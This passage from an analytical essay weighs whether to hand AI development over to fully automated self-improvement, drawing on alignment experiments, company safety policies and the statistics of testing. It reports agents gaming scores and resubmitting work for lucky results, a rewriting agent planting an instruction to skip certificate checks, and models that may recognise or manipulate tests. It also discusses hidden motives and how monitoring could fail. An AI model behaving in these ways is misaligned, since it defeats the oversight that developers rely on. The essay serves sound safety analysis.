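| Level of understanding | Grade | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | C | Tests predict behaviour fairly well in similar situations, but developers are often surprised in unfamiliar ones |
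| Explaining motives from training | C | Researchers have plausible explanations for a few failures, mostly found afterwards |
| Finding motives inside the model | D | Three of four teams found a planted objective, but for motives that arise by themselves researchers have only found pieces |
| Changing motives reliably | D | Training can almost eliminate a behaviour on a test, with uncertain effects elsewhere |

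Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour from 22 percent to about 1 percent, which would deserve a better grade than the last one if the aim were only to change behaviour. But to confirm that a motive has changed, and that the model hasn't just learned to behave well in more kinds of test, a developer would need to find the motive inside the model or predict how the model will behave far from any test. Progress on those two levels would therefore raise this grade too, even without a better training method.

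All four grades are for models that people have had months to study. If an AI designed a successor with a new kind of internal structure or training, the successor's grades would start lower, because researchers would first have to find out which of their methods still worked on it.

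## The arguments for going ahead, and for expecting readiness later

Poor understanding of AI's motives is a reason not to hand over the last decisions in AI development this year. It leaves open whether to expect a handover later, how to prepare for one, and whether understanding motives is necessary at all. Opponents of a permanent ban give different answers to these questions, and company statements often mix the answers.

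### Waiting without a permanent ban

OpenAI neither promises full automation nor rules it out. It writes that whether and how to proceed must depend on democratic choice and on "our ability to preserve human control". It said earlier that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". The company has become more cautious about its goal. In October 2025 it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, Altman and Pachocki now expect AI to do a significant fraction of the research by then, working with people. They call automating everything unfulfilling and dangerous.

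A conditional delay has an advantage over a ban because it can encourage developers to meet the condition. When a drug regulator turns down an untested drug, the manufacturer knows which trial to run and has a reason to pay for it. But OpenAI hasn't said what equivalent test AI systems would have to pass. "Human control" could mean that people understand the systems' goals, or only that somebody can still switch them off.

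Even people who want to specify the conditions for going ahead find it hard. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes an October event at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where a working group tried to list such conditions. One person could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions as varied as fixing cybersecurity weaknesses, the AI not taking over most of the universe with space probes, and deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems.

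Conitzer, a computer scientist, thinks the conditions differed so much because people imagined different outcomes. Some pictured today's AI, but far better at hacking and proving theorems. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can follow. A third possibility is AI whose concepts people can't understand, so that asking people for approval would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity would help a lot with the first outcome and hardly at all with the last.

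The person who declined to take part has the strongest case if that last outcome is likely, because people then couldn't gather understandable evidence about a successor's motives. A developer might reply that it would stop before reaching such systems. But somebody would have to notice when to stop and have the power to do it, and full automation removes that power.

The case for a temporary delay would look weaker if several more years of research left people no better at predicting what unfamiliar models will do, because the delay would then amount to a permanent ban. People who can imagine no conditions under which they would accept fully automated self-improvement should reconsider if researchers repeatedly identify motives that others have secretly trained into models, including models more capable than any the researchers had studied before.

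### Letting AI do the alignment research

Many people expect AI itself to bring about readiness. Fortune (2026) describes a hope that RSI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, and a fear that alignment won't keep pace with other abilities. OpenAI also gives help with alignment as one of its reasons for automating research, but writes that it cannot assume safety work will keep up.

The hope is reasonable because alignment research is short of people. If thousands of agents can do some of it in parallel, a developer that automates part of its research now might understand its models sooner than one that automates nothing. Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how well this works.

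*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment mentioned earlier in which agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap. A small model labelled examples, for instance by judging which of two chat replies was better, and a model eight times its size learned from those imperfect labels. The gap was the difference between the small model's performance and what the larger model would have achieved with correct labels. Nine Claude agents proposed methods, tested them and posted their findings on a shared forum. They did better when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction. Without this, they soon settled on a few approaches.

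The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on new subjects. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them.

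The other experiment, by Chen and colleagues, is the one in which agents reduced ten known alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, write a short paper describing it before seeing any result, train a small model for about half an hour, and receive a score. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

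(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark, then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that achieved half on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would therefore score zero overall, so agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easy benchmarks.

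Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more informative result is that agents did no better when they started from a human idea. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

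Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to RSI. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 percent in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

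That is an impressive result for two and a half days of work, and the best evidence so far that a model can help align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning. Across the main experiments, monitoring caught cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' attempts. Most of it was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. The researchers note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

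People still had the important job of deciding what to measure in both experiments. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents that create benchmarks, suggests that this job is harder to hand over. It reports that people still play a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that the best research results still come from agents working with people. Human ideas made no difference to Chen and colleagues' agents, but people had already chosen the benchmarks, so the two findings are compatible. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

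### A loop with a fixed test

If people can write a good test, they might let AI improve a model repeatedly and accept only the versions that pass. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, built a loop of this kind to make models better at refusing harmful requests. In each round, automated attackers look for requests that the current model wrongly answers, and an AI agent searches for a training recipe that fixes the problem. The new version replaces the current one only if it meets three conditions:

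- attacks succeed less often than they do against the current version;
- the model still answers harmless requests about as often as the original model did;
- it still follows instructions about as well as the original model did.

Comparing the last two with the original model, rather than with the previous version, prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose the test tolerates a loss of two percentage points. Ten rounds could then lower the score by 20 points if each version were compared only with the one before, but by no more than two if each were compared with the original.

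Zheng and colleagues ran the loop on four models. The average success rate of a type of attack not used in training fell from 86 percent to 31 percent. The best result among the leading commercial models they tested was 57 percent. The loop accepted one to three updates for each model, then stopped because no further candidate passed.

The loop was safe to run partly because so little of it could change. The search procedure, the test and the agent running the search all stayed the same. The agent was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that didn't benefit from the improvements. Fully automated RSI would change all three.

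A fixed test also protects only what it measures. Ministral, one of the four models, lost about five points on difficult science questions, which the test didn't cover. A developer can detect such a loss by running another benchmark, but no benchmark exists for motives. A model could refuse every harmful request and still have a motive its developers would reject.

### Errors that nobody catches

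The most serious objection to relying on automated alignment research is that even well-meaning agents could convince people that a dangerous successor is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, make this argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

Before adopting a successor, a developer needs an overall estimate of how likely the successor is to be pursuing a hidden objective. This estimate depends on judgements that experts disagree about and often get wrong, such as how much a test on a small model reveals about a large one. Science has usually recovered from mistakes like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory showed otherwise. In alignment, people might discover the mistake only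 after deploying a system that does serious harm.

Human researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval teaches agents to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. And if copies of the same model do most of the research, they are likely to share blind spots.

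Studies that share a blind spot can provide much less evidence than independent ones. Suppose there is initially a 20 percent chance that a successor has a dangerous motive, and ten studies test for it, each with a 50 percent chance of missing it. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance of a dangerous motive falls to about 1 in 4,100. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that this assumption is false, in which case none of them could have found the motive. Then the chance falls only to about 1 in 41, and a thousand more studies based on the same assumption would barely reduce it further.

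Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents to make these judgements well. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill transfers, or they could break hard judgements into easier ones. But people can't confirm that the skill has transferred unless they can check the hard task, and existing methods of combining the easier judgements don't properly account for errors those judgements share.

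These arguments describe what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Still, Chen and colleagues agree on the main limit, since they confine their conclusions to failures that people can already measure. Agents have shown that they can reduce such failures, but not that they can establish what a successor is trying to achieve.

Conitzer makes a more basic objection, calling fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". If AI takes over all of it, then creating that AI is people's last chance to contribute to alignment, whether or not they get its motives right.

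A supporter could answer that people would only have to align a system of roughly human ability, which could then align a slightly better one, and so on. That first task is easier than aligning a superintelligence. But people would still have to understand the first system's motives well enough to leave it unsupervised, and every later step would have to work too. Conitzer thinks some automated alignment would be better than none if RSI goes ahead anyway, but he compares relying on it to a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in American football. He also has the impression that people who are enthusiastic about automated alignment research don't feel ready for RSI today.

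This hope would be weaker if the agents' methods kept failing on full-sized models or if their effects wore off during later training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a direct test of their worry, in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another tries to find them with the help of agents. If reviewers consistently caught nearly all the errors, even in fields they didn't know well, there would be less reason to worry.

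### Benefits and careful builders

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, has lost sleep over the risks of self-improving AI but works on it anyway. Clune gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. The first is that superintelligent AI could cure all diseases and create abundance without further damage to the planet, which Clune thinks outweighs the dangers. The second is that somebody will build it regardless, so careful people should be among the builders. The third is that self-improving methods can make AI safer, for instance by automatically searching for a model's weaknesses so that developers can fix them.

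The argument about inevitability depends on what other developers would do. The other two arguments are good reasons for careful people to work on AI that contributes to research, but not for people to give up the power to refuse a successor. A person who wants a cure for leukaemia needs an AI that is good at biology, and it makes no difference to the patient whether a human approved its design. Automatic searches for weaknesses also work best on faults that people or a grader can recognise, and a hidden motive may not be one of them.

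Clune's judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks depends on some estimate of the risks. Conitzer replies in effect that nobody has one, because people don't have clear ways of thinking about where RSI would lead. Clune's case would be weaker if companies with careful founders skipped the same precautions as other companies when a competitor got ahead, or if AI under human direction produced the hoped-for cures without RSI.

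### What a year of waiting costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed case that delay does serious harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Waiting isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

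(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be about 33 percent.

This model compares launching immediately with never launching, but people can also wait while research reduces the danger. In a version that includes this option, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The delay is short when safety research is fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when research is slow, because waiting achieves little. If the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

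About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Suppose, very optimistically, that full automation would end all these deaths. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If full automation would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points.

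Hubinger put that chance at more than 10 percent, and a year that lowered it by even one percentage point would be worth the delay. Waiting would be hard to justify if a year of serious work barely reduced the risk and nobody expected the next year to be different. So people who call for delay need to show that they are using the time well.

Both calculations leave out a lot. Bostrom deliberately counts only existing people, although extinction would also prevent all future generations. He leaves other ethical views for later work. Averaging life expectancy also has the strange implication that killing 97 of every 100 people would be an improvement if it let the other three live 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Häggström finds Bostrom's support for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

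For many settings of the model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to a capable system and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Such a pause is hard to combine with full automation, because someone has to be able to call it. His argument supports building the technology soon much more than it supports fully automating its development.

### Bounding behaviour without understanding motives

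People live and work with others whose motives they can't see. A bank doesn't know whether a new cashier is honest, so it counts the money at the end of the day. Some researchers propose treating AI the same way. *Institutional AI* (2026) allows agents to keep any internal goals, even a preference for deception, provided that rules and penalties leave them worse off if they misbehave. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that property rights make "theft more expensive than trade" without making people less greedy.

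The o3 experiment somewhat supports this view. Changing what the model believed about its grader, without changing its motive, greatly affected how often it kept its promise.

In the simplest case, a penalty deters an agent if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. If the gain is worth 10 to the agent and it expects to get caught one time in five, the penalty has to be more than 50. If the agent becomes clever enough to get caught only one time in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than 1,000.

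The comparison with people is weaker when it comes to choosing a penalty. Lawmakers can choose fines and prison as deterrents because they know that nearly everybody wants money and freedom. The threat of being shut down or retrained deters an AI only if it cares about staying as it is. A developer therefore needs to know something about an agent's motives to be sure that a threat will matter to it.

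Human institutions also rely on more than penalties. Most cashiers would not steal even if the bank stopped counting the money. *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* hypothesizes that people developed a sense of justice because, for most of their evolution, they depended on each other to survive. AI learns a lot about justice from human writing, but it hasn't had to depend on others to survive, so people can't assume that it would behave as well when nobody is checking.

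Finally, a bank's rules work because cashiers don't write them. *Institutional AI* draws its evidence from simulated markets with monitoring and with penalties imposed from outside the competition. Under full automation, AI would write the rules for its successors, check compliance and decide the penalties. Those rules might make the AIs work very well together, but *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which favours such institutions, accepts that better collective performance doesn't guarantee desirable purposes.

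In a good test of this view, researchers would train agents to have harmful motives, hide those motives from the people who set the rules, and see whether the agents follow the rules as they become more capable. If the agents do so repeatedly, developers may need to know less about motives than people who argue for waiting assume. If the agents follow the rules only when they expect to be checked, the rules are not enough for unsupervised work.

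### Bottlenecks and the chance that it fizzles out

Others doubt that full automation would change much. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes several sceptics, including Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, who thinks shortages of data and computing power stand in the way, and Arun Rao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who expects the process to take longer than Anthropic expects. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. According to *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the bottlenecks are structural and won't disappear just because model development speeds up.

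Slow progress is a serious possibility, and growth models allow for it, but it wouldn't make unknown motives harmless. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk of losing control could arise without an intelligence explosion, as soon as companies rely on agents that hide their aims well and do work that people no longer check.

Bottlenecks might even slow progress on alignment more than progress on capabilities, where results are easier to measure, though alignment would still advance. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. But they expect that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, so researchers would need many long runs to see them.

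The possibility that self-improvement will stall is also a weak reason to permit full automation. If removing people would bring only modest gains, keeping them involved would sacrifice little.

Agent work is growing fast enough to test the sceptics' prediction about bottlenecks. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, up from 3.1 in August. The sceptics are probably right if agent work keeps growing like this and models don't improve any faster, but probably wrong if improvement keeps accelerating with no extra growth in computing power.

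### How much partial automation already delivers

All the demonstrated benefits so far have come from partial automation. People chose the failures that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced and designed the test that ReSI had to pass. Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before while people still make the main decisions. The people this progress is meant to benefit also may not gain much from speeding it up further. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's view that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use", and that such limits will still set the pace for most people.

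But partial automation can't deliver the full speedup. Pistillo and colleagues explain why with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process left at its old speed limits how fast the whole can go. If AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole process is ten times as fast. If AI does 99 percent, it is a hundred times as fast. Each further step brings a larger gain than the last, so the remaining human work looks like a growing obstacle. Anthropic already reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input.

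Some of that waiting happens only because a researcher is asleep or in a meeting, and a company could remove much of this idle time while people still made every important decision. The valuable part is the time people spend studying a successor and deciding whether to adopt it. If that work delayed the benefits by two years in total, it would be worth doing, by the generous calculation above, as long as it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by about 1.5 percentage points.

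For now, keeping people in charge of that decision seems worthwhile, because AI can already help with the research that might make a later handover safe. It will seem less worthwhile to companies as the rest of the process gets faster, even if they have learned nothing new about their systems' motives.

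## Deciding what evidence would be enough

A developer can promise to hand AI development over to AI systems "when it is safe" without committing itself to anything. A condition is useful only if the developer could fail to meet it and an outsider could tell that it had failed.

The FAR.AI working group tried to write such conditions. Its leader asked for specific, achievable ones, and the members assumed developers would probably have to meet several at once. Conitzer explained that they disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes: a much stronger version of today's AI, AI that acts in the physical world but reasons in human terms, or AI whose thinking people can't follow.

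These pictures call for different evidence. Someone who expects the mildest one can ask for better protection of computer systems and automated laboratories, and can test it by paying people to break in. If AI runs factories but still reasons in human terms, people can keep learning about its motives after the process starts by comparing its reasons with its actions. If its thinking goes beyond human terms, they can rely only on what they had already established about the systems that started the process. Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could argue that development will stop short of this outcome. That is a reason to set conditions strict enough for it, though a company that expects something milder will find them excessive.

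The group also had to decide which kinds of automation its conditions covered. Conitzer compares people who only approve each step, while AI does all the work, to a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar kind of case, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI's argument about an even more capable successor. So conditions for full automation may have to apply earlier, while people still formally approve each successor.

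Conitzer's condition is that people first learn to think coherently about the possible outcomes, but nobody could tell whether a developer had met it. He also says that leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them. This suggests a condition that is easier to check. Researchers could write down how they expect the next model to fail before they test it, then count how often they are right.

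### Conditions on the process

Some proposals set conditions on how the loop works and who controls it. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security research at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A threshold based on configuration has the practical advantage that an inspector can find out whether the same AI system proposes, grades and adopts a change, even if nobody can measure exactly how capable the system is.

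Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, survey the research and organise it around three requirements:

- **Valid improvement:** the gains are real, and they last through later revisions.
- **Preserved constraints:** each successor still respects the limits on its behaviour, including those on security and privacy.
- **Effective oversight:** people can see what changed and why, and can stop or undo it.

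A loop can appear to meet the first requirement while breaking the second. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. They planted benchmark tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. In response, the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip checking a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks they had never seen. Further rounds on a clean benchmark did not remove the instruction.

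This is direct evidence that a fault can outlast the conditions that caused it. However, the fault was an instruction that people could read and delete, and a motive stored in a model's weights would be harder to find.

Pu and colleagues also find that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement methods focus more on capability gains than on whether constraints and human intervention keep working as the systems improve. To fill this gap, a developer has to show that the same system both improved and kept to its limits over the same series of revisions. Citing one study in which a system improved and another in which a different system kept to its limits isn't enough, because the change that improved the first system might also have stopped its limits from working.

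One recommended design is the paired continuation. Researchers continue one system's development twice with the same budget, once with the old method of improvement and once with the revised one, and compare the results to see what the revision itself contributed. Developers could use the same design to study motives by testing whether successors from each branch side with users or with the grader when the two conflict.

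All three requirements concern what a system does and whether people can correct it. A successor could meet them in every round so far and still have a motive that has not yet shown in its behavior. Meeting them would therefore justify continuing under supervision, but not removing the supervisors.

### What company policies ask for

Several developers have published safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, developers use them to name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. For most dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the threshold concerns what a user could do with the model, but for automated research it concerns how the model could affect the company's own work.

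Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, this threshold is crossed if Claude could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Progress must be twice as fast as both the expected pace and the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI. If computing and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold, and a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

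METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That estimate puts the company very close to this line, though the true figure could be well below or above it. Such judgements are also becoming more difficult because the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

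Anthropic thinks a developer that crosses the threshold should make a "strong argument" on several points. The point about motives is that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, deliberately or by accident, "or are otherwise unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm". The second half lets a developer meet the condition with good monitoring and restrictions while knowing little about motives. This is reasonable as long as people run the monitoring, but it would not support full automation, because AI would then run the monitoring.

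Anthropic also wants the argument to account for possible tampering with the evidence by AI systems, since they might by then be doing much of the research behind it. This standard is demanding and right, but Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. Its firmer plans include keeping records of all critical development work, having AI search them for concerning behaviour, testing its own methods of auditing models, and submitting its risk reports to at least one outside reviewer.

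The previous version of the policy was more definite. If a model crossed the research threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had dealt with them. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. For that reason, it published a report on the risk of sabotage even though the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

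Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the replacement broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. Anthropic argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to specify the right tests in advance. This is partly right, because a test written in 2023 would be of little use for judging an agent that works for days. However, if a company can rewrite its conditions as it gets close to them, they are only a plan and do not bind it.

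Other frameworks also define the threshold by ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "critical" level for models capable of fully automated AI research. One sign of reaching it is that the company makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold at AI that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The main response is tighter security against theft of the model, together with a safety review. A company can use such a threshold to decide when it needs an answer about motives, but someone still has to decide what evidence would be enough to provide that answer.

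### A common limit on capability

In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers share a threshold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so developers should compare their models by how well the models predict it.

Perplexity measures this. A model reads a passage it did not train on and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average.

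Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the score measures prediction and not success at tasks, though it has tracked perceived ability remarkably well.

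OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase. The table gives some of Pachocki's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column shows each figure as the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
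|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which he expects |

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to exceed shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Under the plan described in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the promises would hold until developers understand what their models are doing and have better tools to monitor them. Developers would also agree on ways to test models and to check each other's safety claims.

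Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports two principles from their post: limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

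Where the limit is set matters a lot at the present pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on a limit between those points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes Ord's concern that the change of pace is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its test data is small.

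### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees with the aim and writes that uncertainty about alignment means "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He also published Anthropic's own curve. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises these drawbacks.

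Perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and has produced much of the recent progress. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a log-perplexity of about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them, at 0.876, but scores only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet have nearly the same perplexity but score 130, 133 and 140.

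On these figures, a 2023 agreement not to go below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability has risen 52 percent as fast as it has at the frontier of all downloadable models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If this held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially if a cap pushed all the companies' effort into other kinds of training.

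Kaplan's second objection is that developers can move the score by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Companies also measure the score on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' scores are falling but not the scores themselves. A common test set would make the scores easier to compare, but companies would have to keep it out of their training data.

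His last objection, the most relevant to motives, is that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. The o3 experiment gives this some support, since versions from later in a reinforcement learning run sided more with the grader. A limit meant to allow time to understand motives could therefore make them worse. Kaplan prefers a set of measures covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

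Those additions would make a better alarm, and perplexity should probably be among the measures, because it takes little compute and developers can easily tell whether it is rising or falling. Developers can use a capability limit to decide when to stop, but not to judge whether they understand their models' motives, because two models with the same scores on all of Kaplan's measures could have opposite motives. Pachocki does make lifting each limit depend on understanding AI behaviour, but neither he nor Kaplan has yet said what a developer would have to show to prove that it has this understanding.

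### Why passing tests is not enough

The obvious answer is a long series of tests without a failure. Suppose an agent goes through 3,000 trials and never once acts on a bad motive. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^3,000.

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. So, at 95 percent confidence, a clean record rules out failure rates above about 0.1 percent, but not lower ones. An agent that builds successors might make a million consequential decisions, and a rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 1,000 failures among them. The real number could be zero, but the trials can't show that. As a rule of thumb, n clean trials rule out failure rates above 3/n, so ruling out rates above one in a million would take three million clean trials.

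A thousand failures among a million decisions would be tolerable in many jobs because somebody would notice and correct most of them, but under full automation nobody would. The failures would also differ in importance, since a badly named file does no harm but a bad choice of successor affects everything that follows.

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves in trials as it does in real work. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a trial, only the trials it mistakes for real work provide any evidence. The table shows how this weakens the evidence from the same clean record of 3,000 trials.

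| Share of trials the agent recognises | Trials that count | Failure rate still possible | Possible failures in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |

More trials of the same kind help very little here. If an agent recognises 99 percent of them, it takes 300,000 trials to provide as much evidence as 3,000 that it couldn't recognise. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the trials the agent recognises. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its scaling policy, where it declines to give guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

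The same arithmetic applies to an agent that never recognises a test, if different motives would lead to the same behaviour in most of the trials. If serving users and seeking high marks conflict in only 30 of the 3,000 trials, only those 30 help to show which aim the agent has.

Testers can learn more from each trial by drawing trials from real work, by concentrating on cases where motives conflict, and by changing what the agent believes, as in the o3 experiment, without mentioning loyalty in the test. But a count of successes still covers only one agent, and it restarts from zero when that agent builds a successor with different training.

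### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence about an agent's motives is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Full automation waits if developers must show that the motives are acceptable, and goes ahead if critics must show that they are bad. With present methods, most investigations of a new model's motives would end without a clear answer, so the burden of proof would often decide the outcome.

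Developers are better placed than their critics to carry the burden of proof. They have the model, its training data, its earlier versions and the computing power to study them, while outsiders see only what a company agrees to show. Even METR, which had far more access to Anthropic than most outsiders get, could not publish most of its best evidence. If critics had to show that a model has bad motives, companies would benefit from keeping their records closed.

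The consequences of a mistake also favor caution. A regulator or board that wrongly refuses full automation can reverse its decision as soon as better evidence arrives, although the delay will have harmed people who needed a cure in the meantime. If it wrongly permits full automation, people may lose the power to reverse that decision or any other.

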